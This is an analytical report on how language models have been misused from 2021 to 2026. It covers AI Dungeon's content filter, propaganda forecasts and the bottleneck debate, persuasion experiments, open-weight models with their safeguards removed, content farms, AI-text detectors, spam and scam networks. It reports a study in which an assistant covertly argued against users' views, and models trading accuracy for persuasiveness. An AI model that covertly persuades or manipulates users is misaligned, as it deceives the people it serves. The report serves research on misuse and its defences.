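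Latitude introduced a filter in late April without telling players, and it often blocked innocent stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character couldn't hug her children goodbye, and a blocked story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. Utah Business found that even mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger the filter. Players were even angrier that Latitude's staff might read private stories that the system had flagged.

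One of the few measurements of how people used AI Dungeon comes from a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps, who found a flaw that exposed private stories. Before deleting the data, the researcher analysed what players had typed in 188,000 adventures from four days in April. *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reports that 31.4% of the adventures contained explicit sexual language. The share rises to 46.3% when words with both sexual and innocent meanings are also counted.

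These figures cover all sexual content and don't show how many stories involved children. A single word was enough to put a whole adventure in a category, so the figures don't mean that a third of the game's text was pornographic. But the word list was incomplete, and the researcher considered the percentages lower bounds. The figures also can't serve as a rate of misuse, because much of this use was private fiction that may have harmed nobody. One player told Vice that the game helped them deal with their own experience of childhood sexual abuse.

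The model was also responsible for some of the content. The Utah Business reporter, playing with the game's safe mode turned off, began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, and it soon became extremely graphic. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, said the pornographic side of the game was "not something we expected". Latitude later acknowledged that its fine-tuning texts contained unsafe material, and said that OpenAI's underlying model did too. Some players therefore lost their accounts over passages they had not written. This report treats the episode as a mix of misuse by some players and model error, which a count of flagged stories would not separate.

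In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff review private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Some players had already looked to a rival called NovelAI, which planned to use the open-weight model GPT-Neo and attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days, before it had a product. Both developments moved requests out of OpenAI's view, so a later fall in sexual content on GPT-3 could simply mean that people were generating it with other models.

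OpenAI prohibited adult content in November 2021, saying that its system couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Another reason, according to Adler, was that staff worried about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, especially among people with mental health problems. In October 2025 the company announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but it dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time.

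### The missing numbers

OpenAI's retrospective is evidence that people misused GPT-3 in many ways, but it doesn't show which were most common. The company did not say how many of the hundreds of actors were spammers, how many role-players and how many propagandists. The retrospective therefore doesn't show that disinformation was rare, only that OpenAI also found a lot of other misuse.

It is also unclear what total to compare the hundreds of actors with, because OpenAI did not define an "actor". OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API, and that the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. If "actors" meant developers, 300 among 30,000 would be 1%. If it meant users of developers' products, 300 among the million players of a single game would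 be 0.03%.

The retrospective also covers only misuse that OpenAI detected on its own service. For most of the period, people needed OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3, and developers needed further approval to launch a product. These checks may have kept out propagandists more effectively than people who wanted to play a game. The absence of a prominent propaganda case could therefore reflect OpenAI's screening as well as propagandists' lack of interest. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to emphasise that it could catch misuse, since it had just opened the API to many more customers.

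OpenAI said in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. In June 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* that the public still didn't know how many people used generative AI for prohibited purposes, or how often they got past the filters. They argued that companies could estimate such figures without reading every conversation if they took a small random sample, used software to pick out the conversations that might be harmful, and paid people to judge those.

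## 2021 to 2023: Forecasts of automated propaganda and the case against them

In October 2021, OpenAI held a two-day workshop on automated propaganda with CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. Developers still had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3 when the thirty experts on disinformation and machine learning met. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) developed their discussion into the most careful forecast of the period. Its lead author, Josh Goldstein, also led the experiment that compared GPT-3's propaganda with real propaganda from Iran and Russia.

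When the forecast came out in January 2023, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that nobody had yet deployed large language models in an influence campaign. Goldstein told the site that the researchers did not want to wait for large-scale use before considering countermeasures.

### What models might change

Goldstein and colleagues considered who runs a campaign, how they run it and what they publish. Disinformation researchers call these actors, behaviour and content.

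Goldstein and colleagues expected cheaper writing to let more actors run propaganda campaigns. One researcher had already trained a freely available model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. The team also expected marketing firms that sell propaganda to become more important. Such firms could probably get access to a restricted model because they also have honest uses for it.

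As for behaviour, Goldstein and colleagues foresaw that campaigns could grow larger, that chatbots could argue with targets one at a time, and that operators could flood the channels through which officials ask for public opinion. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers later could not tell them from comments by people. In another experiment, researchers sent 7,132 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often, and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

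The change in content could make campaigns harder to detect. Misused idioms and identical posts often expose fake accounts. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site called Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. An editor who had received one of their articles noticed and began investigating. Another Russian operation then hired real freelancers, but they grew suspicious and exposed it too. A model that writes original articles quickly would reduce the need to plagiarise or hire freelancers.

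Goldstein and colleagues identified four things a propagandist needs, each of which gives defenders a chance to intervene.

| What the propagandist needs | Example of a countermeasure | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Developers build models that keep closer to the facts | A determined state can build its own |
| Access to the model | Providers restrict who may use it and for what | Other models are free to download |
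| A way to distribute the text | Platforms make users prove they are human | Operators can buy new SIM cards or hire people to pass the test |
| An audience that believes it | Institutions teach people to spot fake accounts | Models may avoid the mistakes that people learn to look for |

They found no countermeasure that was technically feasible, practical for institutions, free of serious side effects and highly effective.

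They had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how the models would be used. That would depend on whether larger models developed new persuasive abilities, whether propagandists invested in their own models, whether governments agreed not to use them, and when easy tools became available. Easy tools were already available when the forecast appeared, since ChatGPT had been released a few weeks earlier.

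A more basic uncertainty was whether influence operations work at all. Goldstein and colleagues cited a study of American Twitter users in late 2017, which found that interacting with accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Making campaigns cheaper may not matter much if they achieve nothing.

### The bottleneck argument

Kapoor and Narayanan made this point two months later in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay on the leak of Meta's model. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave a fuller version later that year in *Misinformation reloaded?*. Their argument has three premises: lies were already easy to produce, the means of reaching people are scarce, and people mostly believe misinformation that suits them. If so, a model that only makes writing easier removes an obstacle that was not holding propagandists back. To refute the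 argument, a forecaster has to show that models also help propagandists reach people or be believed.

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Goldstein's co-author Musser (2023) used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate that a human-written post cost about $0.44. A model can draft one for about a cent, but a person has to check it. If that person can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model saves money as long as more than one draft in five is usable. Musser did not know how fast propagandists work, so he tried 10,000 combinations of plausible values. On average, the model began to save money when one draft in four was usable. With three usable drafts in four, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs.

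Only an organisation that could already afford $4.4 million of writing would save $3 million. At the same rate, a small group that needs 10,000 posts would save about $3,000. This supports the sceptics. However, the price of a post doesn't measure its quality, and Musser thought his model understated the benefit for that reason. Propagandists who write badly in a foreign language might gain more from fluent, varied text than from the saving.

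Reaching people is harder than writing the text. Musser noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Simon, Altay and Mercier added that attention is finite, so people will not necessarily see more misinformation when more is produced. But language models could also help with distribution. Platforms find many networks because their accounts repeat the same text, so a model that varies the wording could delay their detection, though how long depends on what other signs the platforms can use. Writing is also most of the work when a channel already has a reader, as the Idaho consultation and legislators' offices do.

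Simon, Altay and Mercier base the premise about demand on evidence that the average internet user sees very little misinformation and that a small, vocal minority consumes most of it. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that, by one estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh it.

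That estimate concerns people's whole information diet, but a campaign can do damage without changing it. Some operations only try to distract people from an unwelcome story, and others need only a few followers. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. It did so without a language model, which is also evidence that writing wasn't the obstacle.

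Propaganda might also create its own demand over time. Goldstein and colleagues cited the 1980s Soviet campaign that blamed the US government for creating HIV. In a 2005 study, 27% of African Americans still believed that HIV came from a government laboratory, though the figure doesn't measure how many would have believed it without the Soviet campaign. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their own evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

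### What cheaper writing does to profit and to reach

Cheaper text can matter much more to a spammer than to a propagandist, even if their costs are identical. Suppose, using invented figures, that each spends $1,000 a month on writing and $9,000 on accounts and delivery, and reaches 100,000 people. The spammer sells $10,500 worth of diet pills, for a profit of $500. If a language model cuts the cost of writing by 90%, each saves $900 a month, and the spammer's profit rises to $1,400.

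| Invented monthly figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $100 |
| Accounts and delivery | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total cost of reaching 100,000 people | $10,000 | $9,100 |
| People the propagandist can reach for $10,000 | 100,000 | about 110,000 |
| Spammer's profit from 100,000 people | $500 | $1,400 |

If the propagandist spends the $900 on reaching more people, the audience grows by only 10%, because most of the cost of reaching them has not changed. The spammer's profit nearly triples with no extra readers, because profit is the small amount left after costs and a modest saving can multiply it.

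The saving also draws new people into the business. A spam campaign with sales of $9,500 would have lost $500 before, but now it earns $400. If many people notice this, they will compete for the same customers and profits will fall again, but the volume of spam will have grown. This fits the later rise in bulk text produced for profit.

Kapoor and Narayanan had also doubted that cheaper text would help spammers. Their point about deliberately unpersuasive messages came from a paper by Cormac Herley. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done years of research in Nigeria and found that scammers' stories became more plausible over time. They called this a compelling reason not to rely on Herley's argument about Nigerian scams. Even if finding victims is the bottleneck, the spammer in the example gains from cheaper text.

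The gain in audience depends on the share of the budget spent on writing. If that share were half, the same 90% cut would increase the audience by 82%. Musser's remark about the cost of accounts suggests a smaller share, but he gave no figure. The example also assumes that the model's text is as effective as a person's, which may be wrong if readers can reply.

### The objection from conversation

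The bottleneck argument concerns bulk text, and Kapoor and Narayanan had made an exception for personalised conversation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside in a footnote as speculative. This was a major omission, because a persuasive chatbot would help propagandists convince people as well as reduce the cost of producing text.

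Later experiments confirmed that conversation is more persuasive than a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

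The same experiments also supported the sceptics on personalisation. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence added far more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Safeguards on the leading models might not help much, because the researchers made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. They had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

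Models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. They also raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did in the same kind of text chat. But when the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the advantage therefore came from producing a lot of text quickly, which seems to matter more within a conversation than the bottleneck argument implies.

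In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a model increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. All of the participants had agreed to talk to the model, and the researchers cautioned that it may be hard to get people to engage in this way outside a paid survey.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used an AI assistant for everyday tasks. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary).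 A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, since even the people who heard the assistant's arguments moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A brief aside in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

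This tested what an AI company could do to its own users, so it does not settle what propagandists could do with fake personas. A propagandist can use a persona to raise any subject repeatedly, but must first persuade a stranger to reply, so reach is again a problem. Low success rates matter less to fraudsters, because one victim in ten thousand may pay for the whole operation, whereas one changed vote in ten thousand will rarely decide an election.

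### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in early 2023 was a rough natural experiment, because the best models had until then stayed behind their developers' safeguards. People coordinating on 4chan spread the model, which, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, was reportedly about as good as the one behind Google's chatbot, Bard.

Many experts feared a surge in scams and disinformation. Shortly before the leak, Goldstein and colleagues had written that they did not know whether restrictions on commercial models discouraged propagandists, or whether propagandists could switch to open models without losing anything. Kapoor and Narayanan expected little change, because models only slightly less capable had been public for years.

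Musser worked out what a propagandist concerned only with cost would do. If a provider detected one in every thousand of the propagandist's requests and closed the account each time, adapting an equally good open model for $600 would be cheaper for any campaign of more than about 130,000 posts. Monitoring also becomes much less effective once a good alternative exists. Musser estimated that if the open model were 90% as reliable as the commercial one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. But he suspected that propagandists would choose whatever was easiest to use, even if it cost more.

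Later events fit his suspicion. By August 2023 Musser could point to networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusals, apparently by mistake. Suspicious use had therefore appeared within the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan set as their test, but it involved a commercial model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI later banned the accounts of a group of propagandists who were very likely in Russia, where it does not offer ChatGPT. They had disguised their location to get access and used ChatGPT to write English comments for social media.

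Propagandists did eventually take up open-weight models. In March 2024, the security company Recorded Future identified CopyCop, a Russian network that used language models to plagiarise and slant articles from real news outlets (*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*). A later report by the company, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, found that the network was probably writing articles with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. The network's tactics were broadly unchanged, and its reach, resilience and credibility had improved only marginally.

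CopyCop is one network, and Llama 3 is a later model that Meta released deliberately. This limited evidence supports both the forecasters who said that propagandists would use open models and the sceptics who said that doing so would make little difference. A model without safeguards may still matter to an operator who has lost access to commercial ones, since no company can revoke access to it.

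The leak was a poor experiment in other respects, because ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two, and because private use of LLaMA went unseen. Matt Salganik, a colleague of Kapoor and Narayanan, asked them whether malicious use might be harder to detect than other uses. He compared the problem to wildlife surveys, in which biologists give extra weight to species that are hard to spot. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that this was possible but implausible, because software could recognise machine-written text fairly well in large quantities. They were probably too confident, since the Twitter network that Yang and Menczer discovered evaded detection.

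### The World Economic Forum's ranking

Experts remained concerned despite the sceptics' arguments. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024), which hosts the annual Davos meeting, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It linked the risk to the spread and possible misuse of generative AI. Extreme weather came second and societal polarisation third. Environmental risks dominated the separate ten-year ranking. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the two-year ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in academia, business, government, international bodies and civil society.

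The ranking is a good measure of what the experts feared, but it is a poor forecast. The experts came from many fields, and probably few of them studied misinformation. They rated the severity of each risk, which is difficult to check against later events, and the misinformation category includes lies that people write themselves. An expert could therefore accept the whole bottleneck argument and still rank misinformation first.

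Misinformation again ranked first among near-term risks in January 2025, according to *Disinformation and societal polarisation among top near-term risks* (Delaney, 2025). By then a year of major elections had passed, and generative AI had not had the outsized effects on them that people had predicted, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025).

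## 2023 to 2026: Spam, content farms and search manipulation

Cheaper writing most helps people who work on thin profit margins. Such people, including email spammers, sellers of machine-written books and owners of content farms, began using language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Content farms were already an old problem. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began tracking AI-generated content farms in 2023. MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation* reports that NewsGuard said cheap, easy content farms were one reason it was founded five years earlier.

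### How a page earns money

The owner of a content farm looks for phrases that people often type into a search engine but that few pages answer well, such as a question about freezing boiled eggs. The owner publishes a page for each phrase and tries to get it near the top of the search results. An advertising network then pays the owner for the advertisements that visitors see or click, or a shop pays a commission when visitors follow an "affiliate" link and buy something.

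A language model can suggest search terms, but it saves the most money by writing the pages. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) generated more than 17,000 pages on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page, to test a method of detecting machine-written sites. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the cost of a human-written page at hundreds of dollars, though cheap freelancers charge much less. A model helps less with ranking, which remains a bottleneck because only a few pages can appear at the top of the results.

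A page breaks even when the income from its visits covers its cost. At a hypothetical advertising rate of $10 per thousand visits, each visit earns one cent.

| Cost of writing a page | Visits needed to break even | Visits needed if only one page in 100 attracts anyone |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (professional writer) | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| $5 (cheap freelancer) | 500 | 50,000 |
| 2 cents (language model) | 2 | 200 |

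In the last column, only one page in 100 succeeds, and its revenue has to cover the cost of the other 99. A site owner with a language model can afford that failure rate, and can also target phrases that only a few hundred people will ever search for. Hosting and domain names raise the real threshold, but each extra page adds little to those costs.

One group of 18 sites that He and Govindan found sends its advertising income to a single account. Each site covers one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites hold more than 290,000 posts. At two cents per post, writing them would have cost about $5,800, compared with $1.45 million at a freelancer's rate of $5.

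Some site owners don't need readers. Another group of 32 near-identical sites carried no advertisements or affiliate links, but all of them linked to sites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to raise their search rankings. Owners can also take over an abandoned web address that already has a reputation. CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, and later hosted generic blog posts about subjects from the weather to tattoos.

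Machine-written text also seems to have led sites to publish more. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured before and after ChatGPT's release from older sites that appeared in search results. The typical site that had switched to machine-written text had 2.3 times as many new pages afterwards, compared with 0.7 times as many for the typical site that hadn't. The archive doesn't capture every page, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how much the sites published.

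### How much of the web is machine-written

NewsGuard counts news and information sites that consist mostly or entirely of AI-generated text and have little human oversight. According to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*, it had found 150 when it opened its tracking centre and later found 966 in 16 languages. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that the count had reached 3,006 by 17 March 2026.

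The count had doubled to 3,000 in a year, an average increase of about 125 sites a month, but The Decoder reported that NewsGuard was by then adding 300 to 500 a month. Either the sites had begun to multiply much faster or NewsGuard, which had just started using a detector made by Pangram Labs, had become better at finding them. NewsGuard (2026) also sells the list, and its definition includes sites that spread propaganda as well as those run only for advertising income. The list is useful as a record of known cases, but the count doesn't measure what share of the web these sites make up.

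Researchers estimate the AI-generated share of the web by running a detector on random samples from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in many languages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers 490,000 English pages. Graphite examined 55,400 English articles, and He and Govindan classified 117,000 whole sites using 15 pages from each.

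| Researchers | What they counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, in any language | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages with signs of AI authorship | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, among dated pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-generated | First quarter of 2026 | about 50% |
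| He and Govindan | English sites made up mostly of machine-written text | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

Most of these figures differ because they are shares of different totals. The web contains decades of older pages that no language model could have written, so AI's share of new articles is much higher than its share of all pages.

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used the same archive and the same open-weight detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, which make up about 42% of the archive. Even if people wrote every one of those pages, including them would lower the English figure only to about 19%. The rest of the gap may be because Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detector missed, while Pew counted the pages that scored above a fixed threshold.

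Graphite's estimate of AI's share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI's share of all pages can rise while its share of new articles stays flat, because older pages contain less AI text. But this doesn't explain why the growth sped up, which may be due to faster publishing or to AI text on pages that Graphite left out, such as product descriptions.

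Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors, has a commercial interest in the subject. It suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search, a conclusion that favours agencies offering something better. However, Graphite published its data and error rates, and Pew's figure of 35% for recent pages makes a large share plausible.

None of these studies measured misuse. A detector flags machine-written text whether it is a plumber's description of a repair service or a fake recipe blog. Almost 80% of the machine-written sites in He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample had a clear financial incentive, compared with 60% of other sites, but many belonged to ordinary businesses such as heating contractors and clinics. People also use language models to write job postings, press releases and consumer complaints, which may be accurate. If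 these businesses are as common as they appear, content farms must make up well under 20.9% of sites, but nobody has measured their share.

### How detector errors distort an estimate

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as machine-written. It matters most when machine-written text is rare. Graphite's first study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a detector that flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT. People must have written nearly all of those articles. The detector missed 0.6% of the AI articles that Graphite generated to test it.

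The share of text that a detector flags includes both the machine-written text it catches and the human-written text it flags by mistake. The true machine-written share is the flagged share minus the false-positive rate, all divided by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This detector has a detection rate of 99.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.2%. If it flagged 5% of a sample, the true share would be (5 − 4.2) ÷ (99.4 − 4.2), or about 0.8%, so the flagged share would be about six times the true one. If it flagged 50%, the true share would be about 48%, close to the flagged share.

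False positives could explain an apparent rise in AI text in 2022, but not most of the text that detectors flag now. Graphite later averaged the results of three detectors with false-positive rates below 2%, and its estimates fell by only 3.3 percentage points on average. Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate their detectors' false-positive rates, which they allowed to vary with language, length and type of site.

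Failing to detect AI-generated text is now the larger problem for some studies. He and Govindan's method worked well on sites they had made in 2025 with the website builder Wix, but it recognised none of the 67 more they made after Wix overhauled its software in September 2026. It also missed every site they generated with several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector helped them identify all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector. He and Govindan therefore treat their 20.9% figure as a lower bound.

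### Spam email

The best measurement of machine-written spam comes from Barracuda, which sells email security, and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained detectors and ran them on hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. To measure false positives, they assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release.

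By April 2025, AI was generating 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. The difference is consistent with how much each sender gains from automation. Spammers send far more messages and can tolerate more failures, while a fraudster targeting one finance director saves little by automating a single email.

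The spammers mostly used AI to improve their English and produce reworded versions of the same message, apparently to see which ones got past filters. The AI-generated emails were no more urgent in tone than the others. Kapoor and Narayanan had doubted that cheaper text would matter much to spammers, but the rapid adoption suggests that it had some value to them. The study measured AI's share of spam, not its total volume, so it doesn't show that people received more spam or that more of them fell for it. The sample came from emails that Barracuda had identified as spam or attacks, so it may underrepresent those that Barracuda's filters missed.

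### What the platforms did

Google has more influence over content farms than any other company, because it decides which pages most searchers see. Nieman Lab (2024) pointed out that Google probably also pays many of the owners through its advertising tools. In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", which it defined as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. Google explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that the rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. An older rule had covered only automated text, but it had become harder to tell how a page was made.

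Under the new rule, Google doesn't have to detect AI, but it does have to judge the site owner's purpose. That is easy when a site has 20,000 posts about eggs. It is harder when a dentist publishes 50 accurate articles to attract patients from Google, since the articles are meant both to help readers and to improve the site's ranking. Google also banned buying expired web addresses to exploit their reputation, and publishing low-value pages on a respected site to benefit from its ranking.

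In April 2024 Google said that search results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, more than the 40% reduction it had expected. *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), which reports the figure, doesn't explain how Google measured it. The figure also combines the effects of the new rule and other changes with those of work that began in 2022, and it covers poor human writing as well as AI text, so nobody outside Google can tell how much machine-written material the new rule removed.

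Site owners reported that a Google update in August 2026 had again hit mass-produced AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Two months later, Ray (2026), in *Prediction*, expected Google's next targets to be fake authors and attempts to manipulate AI systems' answers. Such attempts would be a new form of search manipulation, because the page has to influence a chatbot's answer whether or not anyone visits it.

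In September 2023, after an influx of machine-written titles, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. The limit would affect few human authors, but it stops only the most extreme bulk publishing, since one account can still publish more than a thousand books a year. A seller can also try to avoid the limit by opening more accounts.

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, one of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples, pays authors by the word and accepts stories from anyone. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 by people in less than three weeks. The machine-written stories were poor and had little chance of publication, but honest writers could not submit their work during the closure.

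### Harmful or only unwelcome

The evidence that AI-generated text seriously harms readers is weaker than the amount of it suggests. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers found evidence that this text had made the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, according to the abstract quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026). Contrary to public belief, they found no statistically significant evidence that it had made the web less accurate. This is reassuring about the web as a whole, but accuracy may still have declined undetected, and an average can hide sites that give dangerous advice.

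Sources also disagree about how often people see these pages. Graphite says that AI articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. He and Govindan found many machine-written sites in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 43.8% of the 10,000 how-to searches they ran in 2025, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site. The sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for others, so Bing hardly seemed to penalise them. Both findings may be right, since the search engines differ and content farms often cover how-to questions. He and Govindan did not test whether the pages were worse than the ones they displaced, so their results provide little evidence about harm.

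AI text is most common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six groups by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026 they found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two least connected groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021. People who mostly read well-known sites will probably see less AI text than the overall figure suggests, although links are only a rough measure of what people read.

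Some of the harm is clear even without a general decline in accuracy. Invented authors deceive readers about who is advising them. HackySackGame.com, a formerly unused address, came to host advice about injuries, where mistakes can hurt someone. On another site, every car-maintenance guide began with a stray piece of formatting code, which suggests that nobody checked the text before publishing it. The Decoder reported that well-known brands also unknowingly pay for advertisements on content farms. That money might otherwise go to publishers who employ writers.

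On this evidence, content farms and bulk submissions do harm mainly by wasting other people's time and diverting income, and only some of them seriously mislead readers. Much of the remaining AI text, such as a bland but accurate description of a plumbing service, is unwelcome at worst.

### How far anyone foresaw it

Forecasters predicted spam better than they predicted content farms. OpenAI listed spam in 2019, though it ranked it low, while Brundage and colleagues expected floods of worthless text to come from attackers. A threat model that begins with a hostile actor is likely to leave out the owner of a recipe site, who wants advertising revenue and has no wish to harm readers.

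Other forecasts were too high. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) compared that estimate with Graphite's finding that AI wrote roughly half of new articles. The 90% figure also covered images and video, so a count of text alone can't test it, but the latest estimate for written pages, 24%, is far lower.

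Threat models gave even less attention to everyday cheating and carelessness. In 2020, GPT-3's researchers listed fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse, but essays never received as much attention as propaganda, although students needed only an ordinary chatbot to produce them. The lists barely mentioned invented court citations. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The false cases began as a model error that the lawyer using ChatGPT mistook for real cases, but the lawyers kept defending them after the court questioned whether they existed.

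## 2023 to 2026: Fraud and scams

Like spammers, fraudsters want text that takes little effort to produce, but they usually also have to hold a conversation, sometimes for weeks and in a language they don't speak. Many of the scam networks that model developers have exposed since early 2025 operated from Cambodia or Myanmar. Criminal groups there run scam compounds, where they often use debt and threats to force workers to swindle strangers online. The compounds predate ChatGPT, so a language model's value to them depends on which parts of the work it makes easier.

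### From first contact to payment

OpenAI divides a scam into three stages. The "ping" attracts the target's attention, the "zing" stirs up an emotion such as desire or fear, and the "sting" extracts money. In an operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" and described in February 2026, scammers used its models at every stage. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Klub Romantis, a high-end dating and escort service, and paid social networks to show the advertisements to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and then sent the target to the messaging app Telegram.

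On Telegram, human workers used ChatGPT alongside automated messages. They steered targets to fake dating sites, which displayed AI-generated announcements of prizes won by invented clients. A "mentor" then pressed the target to complete "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, each more expensive than the last. For the final payment, which the scammers called the "kill", they made up a fee. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct a fictitious data-processing error. OpenAI converts the sum to $12,000, apparently by misplacing a decimal point. Once targets had paid all they could, the scammers blocked them.

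| Stage | What banned accounts used a model for | What else the scammers needed |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Advertisements, opening messages, translation | Paid advertising, phone numbers, social media accounts |
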